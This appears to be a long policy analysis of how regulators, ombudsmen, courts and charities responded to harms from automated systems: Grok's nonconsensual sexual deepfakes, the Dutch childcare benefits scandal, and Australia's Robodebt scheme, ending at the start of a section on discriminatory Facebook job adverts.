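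Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) concludes that the regulator could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service. The Act's main duties cover search results and content that users share with each other. If someone uses Grok's own app to make a nude picture of a colleague, and Grok does not search the internet to do so, the picture falls outside those duties. If the same person posts the picture on X, it becomes shared content, and X has a duty to limit the risk and take it down quickly. Ofcom could only consider whether xAI's service published pornography without proper age checks.

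Other British law partly fills the gap. Since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one, although this applies to the user. On 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation into how X and xAI developed and ran Grok.

Ofcom has moved slowly within its remit. It sent X legally binding demands for information within about a week of opening the case and says it has gathered an extensive amount. On 14 October it narrowed the investigation to illegal content and set aside the duties that protect children from harmful material, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that, in certain conditions, accounts with no proof of age could see pornography on X, a fault X fixed as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom says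 the fault had no direct link to the reports about Grok.

That fix is the only concrete result Ofcom has announced, and Ofcom got it by asking. Persuasion worked as Ayres and Braithwaite expected, but on a different problem from the one that prompted the case. Almost eleven months on, Ofcom has not issued even a provisional finding on Grok itself. If it does, X will be able to respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. Ofcom defends this pace by saying that a fair process produces decisions that "stick", and Clearview's years of appeals show why a regulator would worry about that. Meanwhile, Ofcom advises victims to report pictures to the platform and contact specialist helplines. Organisations can also bring Ofcom super-complaints about practices that harm many people, but Grok drew attention without one.

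### Risk reports that left Grok out

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks their services create each year and to reduce those risks. X had published three reports on its assessments. Vergnolle reviewed them for a forthcoming study and writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) that none mentioned Grok as a possible risk, though X had built it into the platform. In the reports, X treated the protection of minors mainly as a matter of age checks. In one, it called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated the spread of this material on X as low risk.

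X might answer that Grok belongs to another company and is a separate service. Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links and concluded that each version of Grok is either part of X or a related system that the assessment should have covered. She argues for tough enforcement, and the Commission or a court may disagree about which versions should have been covered. The omission is easy to check in the published reports.

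The Canadian commissioner found a similar gap in X's and xAI's assessments. X's privacy assessment covered an older image model and did not include Grok Imagine until March 2026. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, because it considered the account only another way to use existing services. The commissioner disagreed because the account published its images to everyone in the thread. xAI had also rated the occasional production of sexualised deepfakes as low risk and had not considered that many people might make them at once.

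A missing assessment should be a good case for an enforcer, because the Commission can prove it from documents without settling how many images there were or who was at fault for each one. Yet on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the proceedings opened, Vergnolle still treated the outcome as undecided. She points to heavy US government pressure on the EU to relax its enforcement.

The Commission has obtained changes from X before. In early December 2025, just before the Grok images, it fined the company €120 million for other breaches of the same Act. More than seven months later, on 15 July 2026, it accepted X's proposed measures to correct them, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026).

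### Five weeks in Amsterdam

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that helps people who face sexual abuse online, received a surge of reports after the image-editing feature launched. It decided that regulators were acting too slowly to keep up with the harm, as Jahangir (2026) reports in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*. On 4 February it sent the companies a letter demanding that they stop, but got no reply. On 19 February it asked the Amsterdam court for an interim order. The judge heard the case on 12 March and ruled on 26 March, 35 days after the filing and seven weeks after the letter.

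The case moved quickly partly because this type of proceeding is for urgent matters and leaves a full trial for later. It was also simpler because the companies told the judge that they too wanted to prevent child abuse material and undressing without consent, so the only real dispute was whether their safeguards did so. The judge needed only reasonable doubt about the safeguards, which the video of 9 March provided, and did not have to decide how many images Grok had made or whether the companies were liable for them. The companies argued, as in Canada, that users made the images and Grok was only a tool. The judge answered that xAI controls what the tool can do and is therefore the right party to prevent such images. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, also notes that the companies had to prevent unlawful results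 even though third parties wrote the prompts.

The order prohibits xAI from making or distributing sexual images that wholly or partly undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent. It also bans child abuse material there. X may not offer Grok on its platform while xAI is in breach. Each of three companies (xAI, X's American company and its Irish one) must pay €100,000 for every day it disobeys, up to €10 million.

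The Canadian commissioner's report of 11 June reached almost the same conclusion, that the companies had not shown their safeguards to be effective. He could only recommend a suspension, which they declined, whereas the Dutch judge could order penalty payments on similar grounds. But no published evidence shows that the Dutch order changed what Grok would do. Before the Canadian report came out, the companies had described further measures to the commissioner, including a ban on image-making by non-paying users in one part of the Grok app. Those measures may have been partly a response to the Dutch payments, to the commissioner's preliminary findings or to neither.

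Under the order, a company's penalties of €100,000 a day reach their ceiling after 100 days, and no further penalties follow automatically. The penalties would go to Offlimits, not to the state. Offlimits asked for no damages, so people whose pictures Grok altered receive nothing from the ruling. The US civil suits filed in March by three teenagers in Tennessee and by the city of Baltimore are a more likely route to compensation.

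The ban covers only images of people who live in the Netherlands and the making and distributing of images there, according to the official Dutch summary of the judgment (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026). Offlimits and its lawyers say that it applies worldwide. The charity argues that Grok does not check where people live and so cannot lawfully undress anyone (Offlimits, 2026). It may be right in practice, because a company that can't tell where the people in its pictures live can obey a local rule only by changing what it does everywhere. The same reasoning weakened Clearview's case in British Columbia.

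Offlimits, which is neither an ombudsman nor an enforcer, took reports from victims, tested the product itself and used a Dutch rule that lets a foundation sue on behalf of people without having to name them. This worked quickly, but it depended on a charity with the expertise to bring the case and a victim support fund willing to back it.

### The EU's ban on nudification tools

On the day of the Amsterdam ruling, the European Parliament voted for its version of a ban on AI tools that undress people. The final text, which amends the AI Act, became law in July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) and has applied since 2 December 2026. It prohibits anyone from supplying an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child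 sexual abuse material. Penalties run up to €35 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

The ban covers general tools such as Grok even if nobody designed them to make such images. The supplier breaks the law if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse that people observe or report. This gives new legal weight to a victim's report to the company. The ban applies to making an image as well as sharing it, so within the EU it closes the gap that stopped Ofcom.

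But the regulation defines intimate parts narrowly. Its preamble excludes realistic pictures of partial nudity that show no intimate parts, so the new ban would probably not cover most of the bikini pictures that caused the uproar in January. The Amsterdam order is wider because it covers people "partially or wholly undressed". Data protection law and the Digital Services Act still apply to pictures outside the ban.

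Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law when it had not enforced the ones it had. The objection is a good one for Grok on X, since the Commission could already act over the missing risk assessments. It is weaker for small websites that only digitally undress people, because they are far below the size at which the Digital Services Act requires risk reports. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited such sites were still open to users in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. The ten had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. One day is too soon to judge a law, and the Commission has begun to question Google, Apple and Meta about how such apps reach people through their services.

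Breaches of the ban will be hard to prove. Most of the sites ask users to tick a box saying that they have consent. To test what happens next without undressing a real person, Mantzarlis uploaded a lifelike AI-generated picture. No site refused it because of its content, and six returned a nude image free of charge. Strictly, that does not show a breach, because the ban protects identifiable people and the picture did not show a real person. He suggests that regulators will need either a full view of how the sites process pictures or legal protection for tests with photographs that people have donated for the purpose.

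## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: an early recommendation and late fines

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers part of the cost of a nursery or registered childminder. About 583,000 households receive it. During the 2010s the tax authority (Belastingdienst), which pays the benefit, wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded the money back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The National Ombudsman reported on one group of them in 2017, and the Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority in 2021 and 2022. The parents knew at once what they had lost, unlike many of Grok's victims, but they could not find out why.

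### From a flag to a debt

The tax authority pays the benefit in advance, often before it can check a claim, and settles the final amount the following year. In 2013 it began using a risk classification model to choose which claims to check. The Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) describes the model in its 2020 report, *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The model scored each application on dozens of indicators, such as the number of children, and learned from earlier cases. Every month an official checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand, without knowing why the system had picked them. Meanwhile the tax authority could hold back payment and usually asked the parent for evidence.

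One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Being foreign could not produce a high score on its own, but together with other indicators it made a check more likely. The Data Protection Authority found the indicator unnecessary and discriminatory, because foreigners who live in the country lawfully can also be entitled to the benefit and the model could have used residence status instead. The tax authority had already removed the indicator in October 2018, after finding during retraining that it no longer helped to predict errors.

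The model alone cannot explain a scandal of this size. If the number of checks stayed at 100 a month, the model sent officials about 3,100 applications in the 31 months for which the regulator could document the nationality indicator. The families in the Ombudsman's report came to notice through the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), a team that looked for organised fraud, rather than through the model. CAF worked from tip-offs about childcare agencies and sometimes added the model's scores as background.

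CAF's investigations used nationality more crudely than the model did. Between May 2018 and February 2019 alone, staff ran 213 database searches that returned each applicant's nationality, including any second one. After two tip-offs in 2014, staff searched for everyone with Ghanaian or Bulgarian nationality who had applied for a benefit in a certain period, even if they were also Dutch. The Ghanaian search returned 6,074 people who had claimed for childcare.

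Checks did the most damage through the payment rule. Parents had to prove that they had paid all their childcare costs for the year, and if they fell short, the tax authority held that they had no right to any benefit for that year. For example, if a childminder charged €10,000, the benefit covered €8,000, and the parents paid €300 too little of their own share, they owed the state the full €8,000.

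The Ombudsman's report *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("Not power play but fair play") (Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017) describes how this worked for about 232 families who used the same childminding agency. In November 2013 inspectors visited 20 of its childminders and found faults in many of their records, often missing timesheets. On 9 July 2014 the tax authority decided to stop the benefit for every family from 1 September, and only then asked them for evidence. It told the Ombudsman that asking first would have given parents a chance to "create" documents.

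From September most families could not pay the childminder. The tax authority took the view that, because of these unpaid bills, they had also lost the right to the benefit for January to August, and it reclaimed that money. In many cases it also reclaimed money for 2012 or 2013. The tax authority had itself caused the missed payments that it used as grounds for recovery.

Parents could have protected the rest of the year with a new claim from 1 September. The computer system rejected that date because it was already recorded as the end of the old claim. According to the tax authority, the system would have accepted 2 September, but staff deliberately did not tell parents this.

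Families who could not repay within 24 months could ask to pay in instalments they could afford, after which the tax authority stopped pursuing the rest of the debt. It refused this arrangement to anyone whose debt it attributed to intent or gross negligence, so a suspicion of fraud could also determine how much a family had to repay.

### What the tax authority did with the Ombudsman's report

In February 2016 a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, complained to the Ombudsman that the tax authority had left seven of her clients' objections unanswered. The office chose to investigate what had happened to all 232 families rather than treat this as a complaint about delay. It reported on 9 August 2017, 18 months after the complaint and three years after the benefits stopped.

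The families had lodged 390 objections. The tax authority had missed the legal deadline for 41% of them, by 18 months on average, and it upheld about half of the objections it had decided by November 2016. The Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, concluded that the authority had treated the parents as guilty in advance. A year earlier, he had found a similar overreaction in a case where 3,745 families waited three to six months for a different benefit.

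He recommended that the tax authority follow the legal steps before stopping a benefit, tell parents exactly which documents were missing, and review the cases it had already refused. He also recommended an apology and some compensation for the distress, without naming a sum.

The tax authority (Belastingdienst) accepted almost all of this on paper in its reply, *Uw rapport "Geen powerplay maar fair play"* (2017). In July 2016, before the report, it had stopped cutting off benefits during investigations, and it now promised clearer letters. On compensation, it offered flexibility over payment deadlines and instalments, and told parents they could claim damages under the ordinary rules.

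In an internal memo of 8 September 2017, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang de juridische gevolgen van excuses aan burgers* (2017), officials advised the state secretary for finance on whether to apologise. They noted that an apology can calm people and make them less likely to claim, but that the press might read it as an admission and politicians might then call for compensation. They also advised against mentioning the damages procedure in the letter to parents, since this could raise hopes that the tax authority might not fulfil. The tax authority had refused all five claims so far.

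The tax authority had planned to send an apology to every parent whose payments had stopped, but later decided to apologise case by case. In May 2018, after more questions from the Ombudsman, it promised a letter to all 166 parents who had objected. The Belastingdienst's *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2018), a letter to the Ombudsman with the same title as his report, gives the following outcomes for the agency's clients by then.

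| Position in May 2018 | Parents |
|---|---|
| Benefit resumed after checks in 2014 | 14 |
| Benefit stopped, later restored in whole or part | 120 |
| Benefit stopped, no right to it found | 77 |
| Benefit stopped, outcome still open | 24 |
| Total | 235 |

At least 54 of the 77 were parents who had never objected. The tax authority refused to apologise to this group because, it said, they had received money they were not entitled to and had failed to report changes in their circumstances. That may be true of some of them. But the parents who did object won at least part of their benefit in 115 of 166 cases, so it is hard to believe that nearly everyone who stayed silent was in the wrong. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat would have expected many people with good claims never to make them, and here the tax authority counted their silence against them.

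The law was also an obstacle for the Ombudsman. In March 2017 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, had ruled that one of the parents could keep the benefit for January to August because that parent had paid in full for those months. The ruling treated the two parts of the year separately, but within each part a parent still had to pay in full to keep the benefit. The Belastingdienst, the tax authority, told the Ombudsman in *Reactie op uw vragen* (2018) that accepting part payment would break the law and contradict the court's settled decisions. It reviewed 55 closed files in light of the ruling and changed the outcome in five.

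The children's ombudsman, who belongs to the same office, asked the tax authority how it had weighed the interests of the families' children (Kinderombudsman, 2018). Some of the children had written to her about mothers who were ill or had to give up work. The head of the tax authority replied that the law did not make a child's interests a criterion for the benefit. He regretted the harm to parents who turned out to be entitled to it.

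### A wrong answer in July 2017

The Ombudsman's report does not mention nationality or the risk model, and nothing in it suggests that the Ombudsman asked whether the families' origins had played a part. The report covers only one agency, although that agency was one of a series of CAF cases and the report quotes an internal instruction about a letter with the code "DVTCAF11".

The Data Protection Authority asked the same question that summer. In April 2017 someone had tipped it off that the tax authority was recording the second nationality of Dutch parents and checking foreigners more often, and on 6 July it wrote to the tax authority. Twelve days later the tax authority's director-general replied that it held no data on second nationality and did not use nationality to select people for checks. Both statements were wrong. In May 2018 the tax authority's systems still listed 1.4 million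 people with two nationalities.

The regulator could have demanded documents, but for more than a year it did not follow up on the reply. The official *Tijdlijn contacten met AP rondom (tweede) nationaliteit* (a timeline of contacts with the regulator) lists no further contact until 26 November 2018, when the regulator asked about papers the government had sent to parliament in confidence. The director of the tax authority's benefits office admitted that the 2017 answer had been incorrect only when inspectors visited on 25 April 2019.

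The tax authority also told the Ombudsman in writing that neither a second nationality nor a migration background was a reason for selection. That was accurate for the risk model, which ignored second nationalities, but it left out the model's indicator for whether someone was Dutch. An ombudsman who asks the wrong question can miss relevant information even when the answer is true.

Inspectors looking for old searches found that an employee had deleted them, citing data protection rules. One result survived among another employee's files. The regulator could prove that someone had ordered a monthly count of all applicants by nationality in July 2013, but not how long the monthly counts continued. It may have lost other evidence because of the delay, though nobody can say how much.

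### Fines that the state pays to itself

The regulator published its findings in July 2020 and the finance minister accepted them in September, but the fine came 14 months later. A spokesperson told the IT news site Computable that the regulator needed more time to formulate a sanction and lacked the staff. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, dated 25 November 2021, imposed €2.75 million for three breaches: keeping Dutch people's second nationalities, using nationality in the risk model, and using it to look for organised fraud. The regulator had decided that its usual limit of €1 million per breach was too low for conduct this serious, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*.

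In April 2022 the Dutch data protection authority fined the Tax Administration another €3.7 million for a blacklist of people suspected of fraud. The list held details of at least 244,000 people, and officials consulted it when they assessed tax returns and benefit claims. The EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'*, a notice from the European board of data protection regulators, breaks the fine down by breach. The largest part, €1 million, was for having no legal basis for the list. Another €450,000 was for waiting over a year to ask the Tax Administration's own privacy supervisor about the list's risks.

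A fine on a company takes money from its owners, who can replace the managers. The tax authority has no such owners. In a written answer to a member of the lower house, ministers said the fine came out of the authority's own budget, which is part of the finance ministry's (Tweede Kamer, 2022). Penalties go to the state, so the fine moved public money from one account to another. Any loss fell on the service that taxpayers and benefit claimants rely on.

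The parents received nothing from either fine. The fines totaled €6.45 million, enough to pay 215 parents the €30,000 that the government later promised each victim, but the Ombudsman had written about more parents than that.

The regulator's formal finding mattered more than the fines. The minister conceded that the tax authority should never have used nationality in this way, and the regulator kept the tax authority under closer supervision. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the regulator finished investigating a risk database called RAM and six similar systems. A month later, it asked for a plan to test the tax authority's selection tools against the rules on automated decisions, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie*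 (2025). In March 2026, the regulator's *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026) reassessed how the tax authority organises privacy protection. An ombudsman rarely stays with one agency for this long. Less encouragingly, the regulator still had to ask for a testing plan almost four years after the first fine.

### Lawyers, members of parliament and journalists

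González Pérez did more than anyone to keep the case alive. Besides making the 2016 complaint, she pursued objections on behalf of about 45 parents and went to the children's ombudsman when the first report did not settle the matter. After the Council of State's ruling, Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat member of parliament, submitted 15 written questions, including whether the sudden stop in benefits had caused parents more damage than necessary. In September 2017, a month after the Ombudsman had described that damage, officials wrote in their draft reply that no such damage had come to light.

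Parliament's finance committee sent its own questions in March 2018. In a debate in the 2018–19 session, recorded by the Tweede Kamer, a member counted six sets of written questions, reports by both ombudsmen and a cancelled debate before the tax authority apologised. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reported that the Ombudsman tried again after the Council of State ruled for another of the families, asking state secretary Menno Snel to find a solution for all 235 families.

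Journalists turned a dispute about procedure into one about discrimination. RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw reported that the tax authority had taken parents' second nationality into account, and the Data Protection Authority confirmed to RTL that it was examining at least two tip-offs, according to Computable. In November 2019 an official advisory committee wrote of "institutional bias", a phrase the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch human rights institute, has since cited. A month earlier, the Council of State had finally given up its all-or-nothing reading of the payment rule.

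A parliamentary inquiry questioned ministers, officials and the Ombudsman in public in November 2020 and published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the next month. A few days later, the government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, more than three years after the Ombudsman had recommended compensation for 232 families. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

The government set aside €500 million for the scheme in 2020 but later estimated that it would cost more than ten times that. Nearly 70,000 people had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims, but many who had lost more than €30,000 were still waiting for a decision on the amount above that. Some of these parents had lost their benefit more than ten years earlier.

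### Would the power to give orders have helped?

The internal memo of 2017 offers some support for the view that the Ombudsman failed because he could only recommend. Officials were willing to apologise and had already changed their procedures, but they resisted compensation. A binding decision would have put pressure on them to pay, and the 232 families might then have received money in 2018.

The other parents would probably have gained little if the ombudsman had been able to issue orders. He had not investigated their cases, and he had no evidence about nationality or the blacklist. He also could not have ordered the tax authority to accept part payment while the highest court said that the law forbade it. The Data Protection Authority had the power to issue orders and penalties throughout, but it accepted a false letter, took four years and seven months from the first tip-off to the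 first fine, and obtained nothing for the victims.

The record better supports the opposite reading, that the ombudsman exposed the harm and others failed to act. He turned seven late objections into an official finding about 232 families, and parliament used it. The tax authority, the state secretary and the privacy regulator all had the information or the means to go further in 2017. But others also helped expose the harm. González Pérez brought him the case, the Council of State condemned the procedure five months before he did, and the discrimination came out through tip-offs and the press. The ombudsman could also have done more with his existing powers. After finding two mass stops in two years, he could have investigated on his own initiative how many other agencies' clients had gone through the same thing. Instead, he welcomed the tax authority's promise to evaluate its methods in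 his report and invited it to discuss the results.

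## Robodebt in Australia: an ombudsman's report that did not stop the scheme

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees federal agencies, reported on the Robodebt welfare debt scheme four months before the Dutch Ombudsman's report. The Dutch Ombudsman condemned what he found, but the Australian report was milder. The department that ran Robodebt accepted every recommendation but continued the unlawful scheme for another two and a half years.

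The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through Centrelink, started Robodebt as a pilot in 2015, moved it online in September 2016 and abandoned it in November 2019. The software used no machine learning; it compared two sets of records and did a division. The most thorough account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel witnesses and documents.

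### Income that nobody earned

Australian law ties a person's benefit to what they earned in each fortnight. The department took its figures from the tax office, which knew how much an employer had paid someone over a period but not in each fortnight. The software spread the total evenly over the period, a step called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

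Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. She reports everything correctly, but her employer has recorded her pay against the whole year. The software divides the tax office's figure of A$13,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$500 in each fortnight she was out of work. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100 (an invented rule, to keep the sum simple), she seems to have been overpaid A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all, though she owes nothing. The same method gives the right answer for someone on a steady wage, so it was least accurate for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits between jobs.

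Centrelink had used averaging before, but in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the commission's list of changes. Officers used to examine the file and ask employers for information. Under Robodebt, recipients had to go online and disprove the average themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. If they did not, the software raised a debt, and the department could take repayments out of their benefits or tax refunds. The commission concluded that if the pilot's results held at full scale, 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate.

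### The Ombudsman's three months

The scheme expanded in late 2016, and complaints soon reached the newspapers. Hundreds of thousands of people eventually got unlawful debts, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman received only 331 complaints between November 2016 and the end of March 2017. The office opened an own-initiative investigation on 10 January 2017, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), and published the results on 10 April, working faster than most of the other bodies in these cases.

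In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), the acting Ombudsman, Glenn, made eight recommendations for a clearer, fairer and more usable system. He thought better planning, testing and risk management could have reduced many of the problems (Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system*, 2017). He also wrote that the system "is capable of accurately calculating the debt" (quoted in Computerworld, *Ombudsman*, 2017). That was true for people who could produce pay records for every fortnight, but the debts of those who could not were based on average income alone.

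Glenn did not plainly address whether the department could lawfully raise debts in this way, though he had reason to. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told the minister that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March said it would not and did not mention averaging.

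### What the departments kept back

When the Ombudsman's staff met officials on 16 January 2017, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, did not tell them about the 2014 advice. The department then went back to the lawyer who had approved the earlier advice, and she wrote a new one that reached the opposite conclusion. The Royal Commission found that a more senior official had pressured her, according to *Justice for Robodebt*, a lecture by the barrister who led the commission's questioning (Greggery, 2023).

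The department eventually sent both advices to the Ombudsman, but falsely claimed that the older one concerned a different proposal because Human Services had adjusted its plans after 2014. The department deliberately withheld the instructions that the lawyers had received in 2014, which would have exposed the false claim, according to the Royal Commission findings quoted in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The National Anti-Corruption Commission itself concluded that Wilson had corruptly misled the Ombudsman. It did not refer her for prosecution because key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal court.

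Human Services was not candid either. One of its lawyers wrote in January 2017 that the law did not allow debts to be based on averaging. The department's acting head had asked for outside legal advice, but the Royal Commission found that the permanent head stopped the request when she returned from leave.

The departments deceived Glenn, but he told the Royal Commission that he had still doubted the advice and should have referred the matter to a tribunal, as InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports. He had raised questions about legality in his draft but removed them from the final version.

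There was some reason for his caution. An ombudsman cannot rule on a point of law, and an office that wrongly called a national programme illegal would find it harder to persuade anyone the next time. The department responsible for the legislation had also assured him in writing that the scheme was lawful. But without calling the scheme illegal, he could have written that officials had received conflicting advice and that no court had considered the question. The Royal Commission thought his failure to get the question settled did not justify leaving out the draft passage.

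### A shield for the scheme

The Royal Commission found that the 2017 investigation "did more harm than good", as quoted in The Canberra Times. By avoiding the question of legality, the Ombudsman's report lent the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" and gave its defenders something to cite against welfare groups, journalists and the opposition. According to Greggery, both departments and their ministers relied on it to maintain the false claim that Centrelink had not changed how it assessed income. He adds that the report crushed many recipients' hopes that the Ombudsman would vindicate them.

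Glenn never wrote that Robodebt was lawful. But as Ombudsman he had spent three months on the scheme and given advice about usability and planning, so readers would naturally suppose that he would have mentioned it if the debts themselves were illegal. The better the office's reputation, the stronger that inference becomes, and officials who knew about the 2014 advice could let everyone else draw it. An enforcer that investigated and took no action could give the same false reassurance, but the problem is worse for ombudsmen because their influence depends so heavily on trust.

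In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission still summarised the 2017 investigation as having found that the system complied with the law. The Commission's footnote cites a copy of the report with letters attached, so the claim may have come from one of the letters.

How much the report prolonged the scheme is harder to judge. Ministers wanted the savings and had defended Robodebt before Glenn finished. But according to the anti-corruption commission, the department paused the system in January 2017, when criticism was at its height, and resumed it after he reported. The critics had a strong case and the department was already wavering, so a report that openly questioned the scheme's legality would probably have ended it sooner.

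The department agreed to all eight recommendations, and in April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) announced "significant progress" in carrying them out. The recommendations were easier to accept because they did not address the main problem, the legality of averaging. The office raised that issue again in 2018 but accepted the department's reply that it was using the best evidence available. According to Abeyratna (2023), in *Beyond 'quiet criticism'*, an official who saw a draft of the 2019 follow-up suggested deleting comments about legality.

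### How the scheme ended

People who challenged their debts often won. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but each ruling settled only one person's case and the department kept using the method. In mid-2017 a senior barrister, Peter Hanks, explained why the method was unlawful to a national conference of administrative lawyers, including some from both departments. The chief lawyer at Human Services dismissed his arguments in her advice to the head of the department.

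The department could not ignore a case in the Federal Court. In early 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought one for a university student, Ms Masterton. The department then discovered that it had counted some of her income twice. It cut her debt to about A$700 and later cancelled it, which led to arguments about whether a ruling would still serve any purpose. Within weeks Legal Aid filed a second case, this time for Ms Amato, whose debt the department could not reduce to zero by recalculating it. The government now had to defend the averaging method itself, and asked the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser, for an opinion. In September 2019 he advised that the method did not comply with the law.

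The government conceded shortly before the hearing and announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. On 27 November the court held that averaging had not established Amato's debt. Glenn could have sought this kind of answer through a tribunal in 2017, but two people with small debts and free lawyers obtained it instead.

### Refunds and two settlements

The government refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts. Beach (2026), the judge who later approved the final settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

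Compensation came through a class action that lawyers filed in November 2019, eight days before the Amato ruling. The first settlement, which a judge approved in June 2021, paid about A$112 million. The Royal Commission later made public thousands of internal documents, which suggested that some officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. This opened the way to a claim for misfeasance in public office, the deliberate or reckless abuse of official power. Two members of the class action sought to reopen the settlement in 2024, and the government agreed in 2025 to pay up to A$475 million more in compensation, plus costs. Justice Beach approved this on 23 June 2026.

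| Position of the claimant | Fixed payment |
|---|---|
| Lost money to a debt based wholly on averaging, or lost more than a corrected calculation showed they owed | A$1,750, without further proof |
| Had an unlawful debt but repaid nothing, or owed at least as much as the government took | A$1,000, with proof of loss |
| Received a letter about their income, but the debt rested on figures they then supplied | Nothing |
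| Became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, to which a Robodebt had materially contributed | None; individual assessment only |

People in the first two groups can ask for an individual assessment instead, which may pay considerably more, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* schedules fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and individual ones from mid-2028. Someone the department wrongly billed in 2016 may therefore wait 12 years for full compensation.

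About 125,000 people registered, fewer than a third of those with unlawful debts, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Those who did not register get nothing from the second settlement. The newspaper puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the whole package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

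### Would stronger powers have prevented it?

One reply is that the Ombudsman's problem was mostly a lack of tools, since no office can report on documents it has not seen. The Royal Commission gives this some support, because it used its strong powers and departments handed over more than 900,000 documents. If Glenn had seen the lawyers' instructions from 2014, he would have known that Social Services was lying about its advice, and it is hard to imagine him publishing the same report.

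But the Ombudsman could already compel documents. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues* reports the commission's finding that the office could have issued formal notices, with penalties for ignoring them, and never did. Instead, it sent requests and assumed public servants would answer in good faith. It could also have taken its own legal advice. Glenn had doubts even without the missing papers, so their absence cannot explain why he removed the passage about legality. Better powers would have made the deception harder, but the office also had to be willing to use them and to publish what it suspected.

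Parliament has strengthened the Ombudsman's powers anyway. An Act that took effect on 15 February 2025 carries out two of the Royal Commission's recommendations, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS*. Agency heads and staff are now legally required to help the Ombudsman, including when the office follows up earlier recommendations. Investigators can search an agency's records directly, from their own offices if necessary, and it is an offence to deny them reasonable help. Direct access addresses a weakness of formal notices, which are of limited use to an investigator who does not know which document to ask for. Civil Liberties Australia objected that the Ombudsman still cannot decide complaints and that the law cannot guarantee a tough Ombudsman.

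Abeyratna would go further and require the Ombudsman to investigate whenever the office reasonably suspects unlawful conduct. That would not have helped in 2017, when the office investigated promptly. A duty to publish unresolved doubts about legality would address the failure better. The Royal Commission's proposal for a body to audit automated decisions across government might also do so, since that body would not have to rely on a department's description of its own software. In March 2026 Kate Chaney (2026), an independent member of parliament, was still calling for a law to govern how the public service automates its decisions.

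## Discriminatory job adverts on Facebook: equality bodies and a court settlement

If Facebook never shows a woman an advert for a mechanic's job, she has no reason to suspect that she missed anything, whereas Robodebt's victims received letters. Employers and landlords pay Meta, which owns Facebook, to run job and housing adverts, and Meta's software determines who sees them. The audiences have often been skewed by sex or race even when the advertiser didn't ask for this.

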